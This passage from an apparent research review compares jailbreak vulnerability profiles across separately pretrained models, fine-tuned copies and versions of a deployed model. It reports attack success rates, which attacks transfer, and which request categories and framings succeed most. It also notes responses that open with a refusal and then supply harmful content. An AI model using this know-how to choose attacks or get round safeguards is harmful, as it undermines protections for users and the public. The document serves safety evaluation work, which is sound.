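To test this directly, two authors made a second set of human labels for 1,200 responses from four models, without knowing which model had written each response or how the judge had marked it. Without the correction for noise, twins correlated at 0.635 and separate runs at 0.479, a gap of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels for the same responses gave a gap of 0.203.

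Judge errors therefore don't seem to create the gap, but they may enlarge it. With so few responses, the uncertainty about how much these errors add is as large as the human-labelled gap. The human labels are also not fully independent of the study's expectations, because one of the two annotators had registered the study's predictions. After discussion, the final label matched that annotator's in 214 of 332 disagreements. Still, each annotator's original labels show a positive gap (0.144 and 0.124).

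### Where the runs differ inside

Chang and colleagues also compared the models' refusal directions, which were nearly parallel in twins (mean cosine 0.947) but close to perpendicular in separate runs (mean cosine −0.021).

Two runs can have perpendicular refusal directions and still refuse by the same mechanism, since one model's representations may be a rotated version of the other's. When the researchers rotated one run's direction to fit another model, it affected refusal on average 90% as much as that model's own direction did. The runs appear to refuse in much the same way but differ in which prompts trigger refusal.

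To test that idea, the researchers measured how strongly each prompt activated the refusal direction in one model. They then set that activation to the same relative strength in a model from another run, prompt by prompt, while it wrote its responses. This closed about 49% of the gap between the usual similarity of separate runs and the similarity of twins. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike than before. So adjusting a single number per prompt can remove roughly half of the difference in pattern, at least in the 12 pairings tested, which all came from one recipe.

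### Attacks on a second run

The ranking of attacks on one model often does not hold for a model from a separate training run on the same data. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of twin pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a twin 2.2% of the time and on a model from a separate run 25.3% of the time. Leads of more than 20 points still reversed on a model from a separate run 8.9% of the time.

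Individual jailbreaks carried over better than the rankings did. A prompt that succeeded on at least 90% of tries on one model also reached that rate on its twin in 75.0% of cases, on a separate run in 60.9%, and on a model trained on different data in 58.7%. Most prompts that fell short on the twin did so narrowly. Of 240,825 combinations of a twin pair and a prompt, only one had a success rate of at least 90% on one twin and at most 10% on the other.

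An attacker's best prompts for one model may work nearly as well on a model from a separate training run. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on each model and tried them on the others. The prompts succeeded 99.4% as often on the model's twin as on the model itself, and 93.1% as often on a model from a separate run. The difference between runs therefore matters more to someone who wants to know a model's worst weakness than to someone with hundreds of strong prompts to try.

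Defenders can use the difference too. If a system refuses whenever either of two models refuses, fewer prompts reliably get through. The reduction was 1.28 times as large with models from separate runs as with twins, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The gain was real but modest, below the factor of 1.5 the researchers had predicted.

### Identifying a run from its failures

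The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues used one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched each of the other 75 models to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, whereas random guessing would get one right on average. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, the matches were still correct 98% of the time.

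The data recipe was much harder to identify than the training run. Given a model from a run that the references didn't include, the same method named the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases (48%), well above the 4% expected by chance, so the recipe does have some effect on the fingerprint.

Both tests were easier than tracing a model in practice. The right answer was always among the candidates, and a model and its reference were post-trained on the same examples in a different order. A real fine-tune usually involves new examples.

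### Changing the safety data

Every model had learned to refuse from the same examples, so the gap between twins and separate runs might have been specific to those examples. The researchers therefore replaced all 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets and repeated the post-training on three base models. Twins correlated at 0.966 and separate runs at 0.788, a gap of 0.178. The same base models had shown a gap of 0.175 with the original safety data, so the gap does not depend on one safety dataset.

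The pattern depends strongly on the safety data. Two models built on the same run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558. Chang and colleagues had predicted that such pairs would be more alike than pairs from separate runs with the same safety data.

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, with the same seed | 0.844 |
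| Pretraining run and seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run, seed and data recipe | 0.779 |
| Safety data | 0.558 |
| Safety data, pretraining run and seed | 0.470 |

The rows on reruns and safety data come from a single recipe. The correlations also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. About 45% of the original safety examples came from a collection called WildJailbreak, which also supplied 2,000 of the test prompts, though none of the examples were reused. On those prompts, models from one run with different safety data correlated at 0.390. On the other 1,212 prompts they correlated at 0.821, more than separate runs with the same safety data (0.773). Changing the safety data may therefore have a large effect mainly on attacks that closely resemble the safety training.

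Each of the twelve models with the new safety data still matched its own run best among the 75 references, but by a narrow margin. Before correcting for noise, the average correlation was 0.530 with the correct run and 0.501 with the best wrong one. With only 50 prompts, the share of correct matches fell from 98% to 14%.

### Other data and larger models

The finding that data matters less than the run applies to the study's 25 recipes, which are fairly similar. They draw on five groups of source datasets, and many are the same corpus with a different filter or a mixture of two other recipes. The models also share an architecture, a size and a post-training method. These similarities help explain why the correlation between different recipes is as high as 0.779.

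Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, a model from outside the collection, had nearly the same post-training as the 150 models, but Ai2 pretrained it separately and on far more data. Its profile correlated with theirs at 0.636 on average. A comparison with only one outside model can't separate the effects of these differences.

The effect of model size is the largest open question, and the trend depends on the measure. Chang and colleagues repeated the test on one recipe with models of 150 and 300 million parameters to check whether the result was specific to one size. The gaps were 0.204 and 0.211, compared with 0.171 at 1 billion, which might suggest that separate runs become more alike as models grow. Other measures show the reverse. When only harmful compliance counted as a success, the gap rose from 0.064 at 150 million parameters to 0.165 at 1 billion.

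No one has run this test on models as large as those in commercial use. Each rerun at 1 billion parameters took about 745 GPU-hours, and larger models would take much more. A developer has little reason to pretrain a large model twice just to compare the results.

### Randomness and late data in other studies

Earlier studies mostly varied training after the base model was finished. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. These scores measure overall harmfulness, so they don't show whether the same prompts caused the harmful answers in both runs.

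*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases in language models, using three fine-tuning seeds to separate chance from other influences. Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that these biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. Their own jailbreak results are less one-sided, since new safety data changed the pattern of vulnerabilities more than a new training run on the same data did.

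Pretraining randomness isn't always the larger influence either. Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older kind of language model, and found that a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on individual predictions than a new fine-tuning seed.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) varied only the end of a pretraining run. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and continued its training in six branches. Each branch was trained on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the earlier total, and then given the same post-training.

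After the first stage of post-training, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then made their refusal rates diverge, although its data was about helpfulness rather than safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the branch that had ended on safety text, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers.

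The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. In a test with two extra stretches of training, branches trained on the safety text last kept much more of their refusal than those trained on it first.

Lu and colleagues used three seeds for post-training but don't report repeating the continued pretraining, so part of the difference could be due to chance in one branch's training. A repeat on Pythia-1B makes this less likely, since refusal again fell less in the safety branch (10.5 points against 25.3). The benefit is also smaller than it appears, because the safety branch refused more harmless requests and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

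These results show that two models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same further training. The differences are again in level, measured mostly on plain harmful requests, so they don't establish whether the branches have different fingerprints. The effect shrank as the final stretch became a smaller share of training. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when it came after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion.

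## Fine-tuned copies of one model

The twins that Chang and colleagues compared had seen the same post-training examples in a different order. A company that adapts a released model to law or medicine trains it on new examples, which may change how often attacks succeed, which attacks succeed, or both. Most studies of fine-tuning measure only how often attacks succeed. The main evidence on which ones succeed comes from attacks that researchers developed on the released model (the parent) and then tried on its fine-tunes.

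### Attacks inherited from the parent

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight chat models on five datasets each: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. They call the parent models "pretrained", but all eight had already had safety training, so the copies began with refusal behavior that they could lose during fine-tuning.

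The main test used GCG, an automated search that uses a model's gradients to find a suffix for each harmful request. Suffixes found on a copy's own parent worked better on it than suffixes found on unrelated models. In another result from the study, suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together succeeded on 40.2% of requests against copies of Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6% against copies of Llama 2 13B. Suffixes from the 13B parent itself succeeded on 9.4% of requests against the 13B copies. The two Llama 2 models share a developer and a name, so for this kind of attack the parent's weights seem to matter much more than the family.

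In six of the seven groups of copies that did not descend from Llama 2 7B, suffixes from the copy's own parent beat the joint suffixes. The exception was copies of DeepSeek 7B, on which the joint suffixes did slightly better (19.0% against 17.2%).

Tan and colleagues also ran the same searches directly on the copies. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over each parent's five copies. AutoDAN, a second search method, evolves readable prompts through random edits and selection.

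| Parent | GCG on the copy | GCG on the parent | AutoDAN on the copy | AutoDAN on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 47.0 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 100.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 82.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 89.4 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 28.2 |
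| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 87.4 | 50.4 |

On average, GCG succeeded 50% of the time when it searched on the copy and 22% when it searched on the parent. AutoDAN kept a larger share of its success than GCG did for seven of the eight parents. This fits the earlier suggestion that nonsense suffixes are more closely tied to one model.

The inherited rates understate how often attacks that succeed on the parent also succeed on the copy. Tan and colleagues count the attacks that work on both models, but divide by all the attacks they tried, including those that failed on the parent. A transfer rate divides only by the attacks that worked on the parent. If GCG broke Llama 2 7B itself as often as it broke the copies (47.4%), the inherited rate of 24.4% would mean a transfer rate of about 51%.

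### Predicting from the parent which attacks carry over

The parent's hidden states, its internal activity at each layer, partly predict which attacks will work on a copy. Tan and colleagues recorded these states while the parent processed each attack prompt. They then trained a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the recorded values with a threshold, to recognize the prompts that worked on both the parent and a copy. They trained it on the results from four copies and tested it on a fifth.

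For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose with depth and stayed at about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer on. It held up when the fifth copy had been trained on mathematics and the other four had not. The other parents showed a similar rise with depth. Some of this accuracy may come from spotting attacks that had already failed on the parent, because an attack counts as transferable only if it succeeds there too. Still, the result agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer well between models with similar representations, since light fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's representations in place.

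Tan and colleagues also tested other ways that companies adapt models, using a stronger attack of their own, again developed on the parent. It succeeded 75% of the time on ordinary fine-tunes, averaged over the eight parents. The rate was 77% for copies with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, also made little difference (74% at 4 bits and 76% at 8 bits).

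A further round of preference training lowered the average to 67%, with a drop of 5 to 13 points for every parent. This may reflect only a general increase in resistance, since a copy that refuses more often will resist attacks developed on any model, including its parent. The stronger attack also provides less evidence of inheritance than GCG does, because prompts developed on an unrelated model often succeeded more than 60% of the time.

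Tan and colleagues also propose a defence in which the company secretly reorders and rescales the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs. For copies of Llama 2 7B, this cut the stronger attack's success rate from 69.6% to 18.2%. Because its outputs are the same, the altered parent should be just as easy to attack as the original. The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, perhaps because the same training steps affect rescaled weights differently. If so, how much of the parent's vulnerability a copy inherits depends on the course of the copy's own training as well as on the parent.

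### How much safety a copy loses

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that training on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful examples does. Later studies confirm that this can happen but differ on how much safety is lost.

Tan and colleagues' copies still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), however, training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate on a Llama 3 model to 75.4%. The training settings or the test questions probably explain the difference. The type of data can't, because both experiments used Alpaca, a standard set of general instructions.

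In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) varied the data and the model but kept the training settings the same. They trained adapters on harmless data from five fields and measured refusal on seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows the change in the average refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Parent | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
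| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did little damage to any model, while fine-tuning on general instructions did a lot to all of them. The effect of fine-tuning on code ranged from almost nothing to a collapse. Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance. Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which publishes the repair software that the paper presents.

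The parent model's safety training also affects how vulnerable its fine-tuned copies are. In *LoX* (2025), a model trained on 22,500 safety examples had an attack success rate of 33% after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 15% for one trained on 65,600. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, though, a version of Llama 3 with extra safety training still reached an attack success rate of 59.6% after fine-tuning.

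Larger models are not clearly safer to fine-tune. In Seth and colleagues' results, fine-tuning on code reduced refusals less in the 8B Llama than in the 3B one, but fine-tuning on medical data reduced them more. In *TamperBench* (2026), models with 32 and 70 billion parameters lost their safeguards about as readily as 8B models. That test used deliberately harmful examples, so it measures how easily someone can remove the safeguards on purpose, which may differ from how easily they erode by accident.

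Longer fine-tuning does not always reduce safety further. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and less common later. After five passes, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average than its parent. The two 8B models were about as safe as before, and Qwen3 4B was safer.

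Some of the apparent harm in that study came from judge errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless responses as unsafe. Such errors can create the false family resemblance described earlier.

These experiments all use fine-tunes that researchers made themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead examined models that other people had published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model, though one scored 6.2 points higher. The group includes the original base model, which never had the instruct model's post-training. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points. Fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss on this measure.

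The safety score may miss some changes. One of the Llama copies went through a procedure meant to remove refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points below the parent. The sample is also small and deliberately varied, so its average doesn't describe public fine-tunes in general.

### Chance in fine-tuning

Two fine-tunes with the same parent, data and settings can lose different amounts of safety if their random seeds differ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of general instructions, using different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

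Scores also vary by chance when the same model is tested again. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7, its scores generally varied more than the parent model's. Comparing two fine-tunes therefore requires repeating both the training and the sampling.

In the same study, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from the harmless data but replaced the human-written answers with answers from Llama 3.2 1B itself. Training the model on its own answers reduced its safety far less, and with one of the datasets its safety improved after the first pass. The damage from harmless data therefore seems to come mainly from new content or a new style of answering, and much less from the mechanics of training.

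The seed seems to change the pattern very little, judging by the correlation of 0.984 between twins.

### Weaker refusals with the same weak points

A copy can become much easier to break and still have its parent's weak points. On the log-odds scale, each of its success rates splits into three parts:

**copy's log-odds = parent's log-odds + overall shift + change specific to the attack**

A general loss of refusal goes into the overall shift. As long as the last term is small, the ranking of attacks stays nearly the same. For example, take the invented model A from the first section as the parent, and suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of every attack by four:

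| Success rate in percent | Role-play | Persuasion | Encoding | Multi-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Copy | 73 | 31 | 17 | 57 | 45 |

The average more than doubles, but role-play is still the greatest weakness and encoding the smallest.

One case study by Seth and colleagues comes close to this. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Refusals fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 96.0% to 81.5% on another. The first drop is twice as large in percentage points, but the odds of not refusing rose about fivefold on both sets.

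No study seems to have tested the idea directly by correlating the profiles of a parent and its fine-tune, prompt by prompt, and comparing the result with the correlation between unrelated models. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) offer a rough substitute in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They ran three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and six of its fine-tunes. Four of the fine-tunes were trained on ordinary data (general instructions, engineering, law and cybersecurity) and two on harmful answers.

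The ordinary fine-tunes were slightly more vulnerable than the parent, with average success rates of 20.0 to 21.7% compared with 18.8%. With 80 requests per attack, the increases are zero to four extra successes. The two harmful fine-tunes reached 42.5% and 61.7%. GCG was the least successful of the three attacks on the parent and on every copy.

Pandey and colleagues also publish GCG's success rates for five categories of request, such as cybercrime and manipulation. The parent's five rates correlate at 0.80 to 0.97 with those of the ordinary fine-tunes, but only at 0.43 and 0.57 with those of the harmful ones. GCG never succeeded on requests about crime against the parent or the ordinary fine-tunes, but succeeded at least half the time against the harmful ones. Ordinary training seems to have kept the parent's pattern across categories, while harmful training changed both the pattern and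 the overall success rate. But each category has only 12 to 21 requests, and there is no unrelated model for comparison, so part of the agreement may arise because some categories are harder to attack on any model.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives similar evidence for prompt injection. It compared a released model called Laya with one of its fine-tunes and found that text that worked on one tended to work on the other. Fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate from 55.8% to 31.2% but seems to have left much of the pattern of vulnerability in place. A second fine-tune with a different seed had nearly the same average, 29.5%.

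Other results suggest that fine-tuning can also alter the pattern. After training on medical data, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of one set of harmful requests and 22.1% of another. Llama 3.2 3B refused the second set more often than the first, both before and after its own medical training. Fine-tuning must have created the 8B model's unusual weakness unless its parent already had it. In Han and Takahashi's sample, three of the eight Llama models became worse at refusing general harmful requests but better at refusing help with cyberattacks.

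New safety data may change a model's profile more than ordinary task data does, given how much replacing the safety examples changed the profiles in Chang and colleagues' experiment. If a company adds its own refusals to the training data, its model could therefore have a profile quite unlike the parent's.

### What tests of the parent tell a company

The evidence for inheritance comes mostly from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues also tested two 70B models, but only with adapters. The stronger attack succeeded on 59% of requests for copies of Llama 2 70B and 55% for copies of Llama 3 70B. All these attacks came from automated searches, most of which used gradients, so it is less certain that weaknesses to role-play, persuasion or gradual escalation pass from parent to copy in the same way.

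A company can reasonably assume that an attack which reliably breaks the parent threatens its own fine-tune, and should try that attack first. It should also search for new attacks on the fine-tune, because in the GCG results, replaying attacks from the parent produced fewer than half as many successes as a new search on the copy.

Good results for the parent model are much weaker evidence about a fine-tuned copy, because training on harmless data left the refusal rate of some copies almost unchanged and lowered that of others by more than 60 points. The company needs to test the exact checkpoint it plans to release, with plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, and to test it again after any retraining.

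General tests can also miss the failures that matter most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on hostile prompts about lending, the share of responses that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The parent model already had this weakness, but a company that tested only with general requests would not have found it.

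## Successive versions of a deployed model

Companies that fine-tune a model know when its weights change, but those that rent one through a developer's service depend on the developer, who can replace the model at any time.

How much of the old vulnerability profile survives probably depends on the kind of replacement. A new generation, such as GPT-6 after GPT-5.6, may have a new base model, and even models pretrained separately on the same data have noticeably different weaknesses. A point release, such as Claude Fable 5.1 after Fable 5, may be the same base model with different post-training, so its profile could stay much the same unless the developer changed the safety examples. In a silent change, the developer swaps the weights, rewrites the system prompt or adjusts a filter, but keeps the name and doesn't tell users. You can't tell from a version number how much of the training is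 new, so the only way to find out how much of the profile is left is to measure it.

### Two attacks on three Claude models

The contrast between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 mentioned earlier comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco ran two automated attacks on both models and on Claude Opus 4.8. Each attack used the same 7,826 harmful requests, in ten categories and 55 subcategories.

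An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attack prompts. In the first attack, a tree search, it wrote several prompts for each request, kept the most promising ones and revised them using the target's responses, for up to three rounds. In the second, one-shot persuasion, it reworded each request once, without feedback, to make it sound acceptable.

A scoring model flagged possible successes during the attacks, and a panel of five other language models then judged the flagged responses. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges found the response harmful. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

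| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both attacks | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Overall, attacks succeeded about half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The largest change was in persuasion, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, a single reworded prompt worked almost as often as a full tree search. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 belong to different product lines, so only the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is strictly a version change.

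Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play templates, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded in less than 0.2% of 46,956 attempts on each model. Franco did not run this test on Fable 5.1, so the study would have missed any regression in that model's resistance to these disguises.

### How the pattern moved

The next table gives the success rates in percent for each category of request.

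| Category | Tree search: Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Persuasion: Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, insults and hate | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Privacy | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Physical safety | 6.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Crime and fraud | 11.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 15.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
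| Information and politics | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 8.8 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Intellectual property | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Advice and manipulation | 5.0 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Child safety | 18.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Child safety was the only category in which Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 under tree search. The attack's success rate fell from 10.17% (76 successes) to 5.49% (41 successes). But persuasion succeeded 34 times on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1, compared with once against Fable 5. The two attacks together succeeded 77 times against Fable 5 and 75 times against Fable 5.1, so reporting only the combined rate would hide both changes.

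Under tree search, Fable 5.1 seems to have kept much of Fable 5's vulnerability pattern, but with higher success rates, except in child safety, the one category that improved. Across all ten categories, the two models' success rates correlate at 0.56. Without child safety, they correlate at 0.84, while Opus 4.8's rates correlate with Fable 5's at −0.07 and with Fable 5.1's at 0.12.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Leaving out the worst-fitting category necessarily raises the correlation, and nine categories is a small sample. Much of the contrast with Opus 4.8 also comes from cybersecurity, where both Fable models have rates near zero. If cybersecurity is left out as well, the correlation is 0.80 between the two Fable models and 0.62 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. The low cybersecurity rates may also come from Anthropic's safeguards around Fable 5, which block high-risk work such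 as developing exploits, rather than from the models themselves.

The models differ more sharply by subcategory. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), exploit development (21.9%) and evading age checks (19.8%), where the Fable models' rates were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%), white-collar crime (31.7%), violence and gore (27.6%) and insults and harassment (27.4%). Fable 5 had few weak spots, but its misinformation rate of 21.7% was the highest of the three models.

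Franco suggests that Opus 4.8 complies when a request calls for technical detail, and Fable 5.1 when the request comes with a plausible professional reason, such as a researcher studying coercion. This fits the subcategories with the worst results, but the study did not vary the stated reason separately from the topic.

### Prompts that got no answer

Some of these differences arise because the models did not answer equally often. Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 for 76.4% and Fable 5 for only 56.1%. A written refusal counts as an answer here, so the rest are empty responses. An empty response can't be harmful, which means that a model can lower its attack success rate just by returning nothing more often:

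**success rate = share answered × success rate among answered attempts**

Franco therefore also calculated the rates for answered attempts alone.

| Success rate among answered attempts (%) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

For tree search, the adjustment brings the three models close together and nearly eliminates Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of answered attempts rose from about 52% to 73%, a factor of 1.4, while the success rate among answered attempts rose by a factor of 1.24. More than half of the regression under tree search therefore comes from Fable 5.1 answering more often.

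Among answered attempts, persuasion still worked nearly 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and about three times as often as on Opus 4.8. Franco considers this a real loss of robustness but attributes the tree-search result largely to how often the models answered.

The adjusted rates are not quite comparable either, because the models answered different prompts. Suppose two identical models each face 100 prompts, ten of which would break them, and a filter blocks 50 of the prompts for one model. The unfiltered model's rate is 10%. The filtered model's adjusted rate is 20% if the filter blocks none of those ten prompts, and 0% if it blocks all ten. Fable 5's adjusted rate of 9.74% could therefore overstate or understate its weakness, depending on which prompts went unanswered.

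The empty responses may come from the model or from a filter around it. Anthropic has said that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate requests than those on Fable 5 did at launch, which could explain part of the rise in answers. Someone choosing a model to deploy can use the unadjusted rates, since a blocked attack does no harm whether the model or the filter blocked it. The adjusted rates are more relevant to what the model itself learned to refuse and how it might behave if the developer loosened the filter.

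### Judges and attackers

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many judges have to agree.

| Success rate (%) by votes required | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 9.91 | 8.68 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 4.13 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 9.75 | 9.35 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Opus 4.8 is the most vulnerable model when success requires one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 is the most vulnerable when it requires three or more. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Raising the threshold from four votes to five cuts the rate by three quarters for Opus 4.8 but only by half for Fable 5.1, so more of Fable 5.1's harmful responses were clear-cut.

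The measured rates also depend on the choice of judges. An earlier version of the study used three judges and required two votes, but one judge confirmed 99 to 100% of the attempts it reviewed and so nearly decided the result alone. The stricter panel lowered the tree-search rate for Opus 4.8 from 11.5% to 8.5%, and its child-safety rate from 27.6% to 18.6%. The five current judges still differ widely, with the strictest confirming 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%.

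Franco read a small random sample of persuasion responses from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, but most of these then gave the harmful content. A judge reading only the opening would have marked them as safe. Nobody has compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on a larger sample for these two attacks.

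A more serious problem is that the attacker changed between rounds. Franco used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion against Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker is better, it could make Fable 5.1 look more vulnerable than it is.

Franco gives three reasons why a difference in attacker strength can't easily explain the whole gap. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should help about equally with both attacks, yet the gap is far larger for persuasion. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make any category look safer, but child safety results improved under tree search.

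The second reason is doubtful. Persuasion depends on a single piece of writing, while tree search has several chances to make up for a weak start, so better writing could help persuasion more. The third reason is also open to question. The new attacker may have been worse at child-safety prompts, and it also served as the scorer in the tree search on Fable 5.1, whereas all the other tests shared one scorer. The panel saw only responses that the scorer flagged, so a scorer that missed more successes would have made Fable 5.1 look safer.

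Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would separate the two explanations, but Franco has not done this. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its exact size uncertain. An eighteenfold rise in persuasion would be large for a change of attacker alone, but no one has yet measured how much of the rise came from the new attacker.

### Developers' own comparisons

Anthropic's tests show a change in the same direction, but a much smaller one. One test in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 uses single harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Fable 5.1 94.67%, so the share of harmful responses rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. With the system prompt of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the rates were almost identical, at 99.54% for Fable 5 and 99.53% for Fable 5.1. A company that builds on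 the model without a system prompt would therefore see a regression that Claude.ai users would hardly notice.

Anthropic also had policy experts read the conversations. They found the new model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise. In some responses about illegal drugs, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, much like the responses Franco read. These observations don't depend on Franco's attackers, so they make a real change in the model more plausible.

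Anthropic's longer test conversations about child safety don't support the improvement in that area. Fable 5 behaved appropriately 88% of the time and Fable 5.1 84%, a difference within the margin of error. The test used simulated users with prepared tactics, so Fable 5.1 could still be better at resisting tree search attacks.

Resistance to legitimate-sounding framings fell in the point release from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but resistance to two other kinds of attack did not. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times on cybersecurity tasks. On an outside test of prompt injection, it was the most robust model Anthropic had measured.

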